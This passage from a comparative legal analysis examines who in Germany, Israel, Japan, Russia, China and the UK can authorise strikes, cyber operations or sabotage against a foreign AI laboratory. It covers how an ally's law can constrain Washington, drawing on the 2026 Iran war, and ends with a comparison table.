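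Germany's BND would not yet have the new powers. Even in 2027, its lawyers would have to find a state of tension or defense, or whatever threat condition the final text requires, and the Control Council would have to agree. An AI laboratory is not a server attacking Germany or a chemical weapons plant. The BND could keep spying on it. If the laboratory's computers were also being used to hack German targets, the agency would have a much better argument for disabling them, though probably not for corrupting the model.

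The two systems differ more in Case 4. The Israeli security cabinet could meet in the evening and have aircraft over the data center before dawn. Ministers would ask whether the strike was nearly certain to lead to war with the host state or the rival, but their approval would satisfy section 40 either way. The 2007 strike on Syria is a close precedent. Israel hit a technical facility in a weaker neighbor in a single night and did not publicly claim responsibility at the time.

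A German chancellor who wanted to order the same strike would have to ask the Bundestag for consent or claim imminent danger, and the Constitutional Court could fully review that claim. The Bundestag can vote within days, so the main obstacle would be the requirement to state a legal basis. A missile attack on a state that had attacked nobody would have no legal basis under the Charter, so the Bundestag could not lawfully consent to it, even unanimously. International law that a US president may set aside thus limits the German government's powers under domestic law.

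### Japan

On paper, Japan's constitution restricts the use of force more than Germany's does. In Article 9 the Japanese people renounce war and the use of force to settle international disputes. The government interprets this to permit self-defense. The law on the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, lets the prime minister order them to defend the country after an armed attack on Japan, or when one is clearly imminent. Since 2015 the law has also allowed this order after an attack on a close partner that threatens Japan's survival. The Diet, Japan's parliament, must approve the order beforehand or, if there is no time, vote on it as soon as possible afterward. The government has acquired longer-range missiles since 2022 but maintains that it may not strike first, which rules out Cases 3 and 4 for Japan.

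Japan has separate rules for computer operations. In May 2025 the Diet passed two laws on what the government calls active cyber defense. The laws allow the government to analyze certain communications data for signs of an attack. They also allow the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable servers used for serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. The prime minister orders the Self-Defense Forces to act when an attack is especially sophisticated and organized. Officials must consult the foreign minister about servers in other countries. An independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance, but officials can report an emergency operation afterward. The laws were to take full effect by 2027.

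The Japanese rule does not cover a laboratory that is only training a model, and neither does section 1642, the US law on campaigns of cyberattacks. The Japanese rule is narrower than section 1642 because it authorizes officials only to stop the harm, not to deter or punish. Japan could help defend an American network against retaliation after Case 2, but it could not lawfully carry out Case 2 itself.

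### Russia

Russia's constitution appears to give parliament more power over military action abroad than Britain's does. Under Article 102, the Federation Council, the upper house, decides whether the armed forces may be used outside the country. A defense law amended in 2009, after the war with Georgia, lists the main purposes for using them abroad: answering an attack on Russian forces there, defending another state that asks for help, protecting Russian citizens from armed attack, and fighting piracy.

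Russia's Federation Council has never been a real obstacle to President Putin. It consented to the use of force in Ukraine on the day he asked in March 2014, approved the intervention in Syria on the day it began in September 2015, and consented again on February 22, 2022, two days before the full invasion of Ukraine. No senator voted against the 2022 resolution, which named no country and left the areas, tasks and length of the operation to the president. A Russian lawyer could still cite it to justify a strike on a data center almost anywhere, much as American presidents cited the 2001 authorization against groups that did not exist when Congress passed it.

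The president needs even less approval for smaller operations. Laws passed in 2006 let the president send special units of the FSB, the security service, against terrorists abroad without returning to the Council. That power would cover an AI laboratory only if its staff were first labeled terrorists.

Sabotage by Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, is known more from practice than from published law. In 2021, the Czech government accused GRU officers of blowing up an ammunition depot in 2014, killing two people. Russia denied it. Russia does not publish its procedure for authorizing such operations, so outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether Putin approves each one, sets general goals, or leaves the choice to the agencies. If an American data center failed mysteriously, a US president would find it hard to tell whether the Kremlin had decided to escalate.

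### China

China's constitution gives decisions on war and peace to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. When the Congress is not in session, which is most of the year, its Standing Committee can declare a state of war after an armed attack on China or to fulfill a defense treaty. The president then proclaims it. None of these bodies has to approve a strike that China does not call a war. In 1979, China fought a large war against Vietnam without declaring one, calling it a "counterattack in self-defense".

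Actual command of China's armed forces belongs to the Central Military Commission. The commission is both a state body and a Communist Party body, with the same members, and Xi Jinping chairs both. The constitution makes the chairman personally responsible for the commission's work. The National Defense Law places the armed forces under the Party's leadership, so the decision to attack a foreign AI program would come from the Party leadership, above all Xi.

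Other Chinese laws specify who can authorize particular kinds of force. Under the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, the State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission decide on "non-peaceful means" against Taiwan and report promptly to the legislature's Standing Committee. If the rival's data center were in Taiwan, Beijing would already have a domestic statute for a version of Case 4 and could notify the legislature afterward. A 2015 counterterrorism law lets the commission approve military counterterrorism missions abroad.

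In December 2020 China's legislature revised the National Defense Law, adding "development interests" to what national defense protects, alongside sovereignty, unity, territory and security. A threat to development interests can now also justify mobilizing the country. American analysts worried that the phrase could cover trade routes, overseas investments or access to technology. It would plausibly cover AI, which China's leaders treat as central to economic growth. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese laboratory or cut off its supply of chips, Chinese officials could describe their response as national defense under the law.

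The phrase affects how an attack can be justified more than Xi's power to order one. He could order a strike before 2021, and the revised law does not require him to launch one. The revision does make it easier to present an attack for economic or technological reasons to Chinese officials as part of the military's ordinary duties. Its wording is not evidence of Chinese views on international law. Beijing generally insists on a strict reading of the Charter, and it condemned the 2026 attack on Iran as unlawful.

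China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 allows its intelligence agencies to use necessary methods inside and outside the country, subject to law, but does not mention sabotage. The rules for approving a destructive cyberattack are secret, as is how much authority the Central Military Commission delegates to commanders. The Communist Party clearly controls the decision, but outsiders do not know how many people take part in it.

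### How an ally's law can constrain Washington

Russian and Chinese law would hardly slow an attack by either country, but the laws of American allies can slow an American one, as Britain showed before the war with Iran. On February 19, 2026, nine days before the war began, The Times of London reported that Britain would not let American bombers attack Iran from RAF Fairford in England or from Diego Garcia, the joint base in the Indian Ocean. According to a summary of the report in The Washington Times (2026), long-standing agreements let Washington use these bases only for operations that both governments have agreed on in advance. Lendon, writing for CNN, cited British media reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had refused because an attack could break international law.

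Britain had reason to worry about its own liability. Under the UN's definition, a state commits aggression if it lets another state use its territory for an act of aggression against a third. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that merely lending a base would amount to aggression, which may require deeper involvement. But it argues that Britain would have risked sharing legal responsibility for the attack. Under the Ministerial Code, Starmer could not ignore that risk.

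Law may not have been the only reason Britain denied the US use of its bases. TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role* relayed The Times's account that a dispute over control of Diego Garcia was behind the refusal. In *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, Starmer (2026) told MPs that the decision to stay out was deliberate, citing the national interest and his preference for a negotiated settlement. He did not call the American attack illegal.

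The terms of the permission Starmer gave on March 1, after Iran had fired on countries across the region, are better evidence that the law mattered. The UK Government's (2026) summary of its legal position relied on the collective self-defense of allies that had asked for help. American aircraft could use the bases to attack Iranian missile sites involved in striking countries that had not been part of the war. Chatham House pointed out that this excluded strikes to protect Israel or even American troops, and that it was hard to tell which Iranian missiles were meant for whom.

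On March 20 the government extended the permission to missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept a similar policy when the bombing resumed in July and also classed the strikes as defensive, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*. According to a defense minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Iran* (2026), the government decides on permissions case by case and considers the legal basis each time. MPs have no formal role in these decisions. UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, proposed by an individual member, would require their approval for British operations and for foreign use of British bases.

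Britain's refusal did not stop the war. American carriers, submarines and long-range bombers can reach most targets without British help. Before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, Britain had also said it would have to approve any use of Diego Garcia, and Washington did not ask for approval. An ally's refusal therefore matters least for a one-night strike like Case 4 and more for a long campaign, in which distance limits how often each bomber can fly. Stopping an AI program for good could require such a campaign.

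Hosts must also consider retaliation. Several Gulf states insisted that no attack on Iran had come from their territory, and Iran attacked them anyway. An ally that agreed to support Case 3 would risk retaliation from a nuclear power.

An ally's law can also affect operations that use no aircraft. British lawyers could approve a joint version of Case 1 more easily than French ones because their governments take different views of sovereignty in cyberspace. In July 2025, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint by Yemenis about American drone operations supported from Ramstein air base. But it accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. If the signals for a drone strike on a data center passed through Ramstein, opponents could sue in German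 courts.

### The eight systems compared

The table covers decisions to attack first. Where practice departs from the written rule, it shows both.

| State | Who decides | Must the legislature vote first? | Speed | Law on secret sabotage | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Only for war in the constitutional sense, by OLC's test | Hours | Presidential finding, or a military order for cyber operations | Congressional committees; courts rarely |
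| United Kingdom | Prime minister and cabinet | No; the convention of a debate is weak | Hours | Section 7 authorization by a secretary of state | Commissioner and a parliamentary committee, mostly afterward |
| France | President in practice | No; notice within three days, vote after four months | Hours | Government orders to the DGSE | Parliamentary delegation, but not for operations in progress |
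| Germany | Federal government | Yes, except in imminent danger | Days, or hours in a real emergency | 2026 reform, with narrow triggers | Constitutional Court; Independent Control Council before sabotage |
| Israel | Cabinet or security cabinet | No; notice to a Knesset committee | Hours | No Mossad statute; prime minister's approval | Knesset subcommittee, in secret |
| Japan | Prime minister and cabinet | Yes, except in emergencies, and only for defense | No power to strike first | 2025 laws, against sources of cyberattacks only | Independent commission, normally in advance |
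| Russia | President | Yes on paper; the 2022 consent names no country | Hours | Approval rules are secret | No effective independent body |
| China | Party leadership, through the Central Military Commission | Only to declare a state of war | Probably hours | General wording in the 2017 intelligence law; approval rules are secret | The Party itself |
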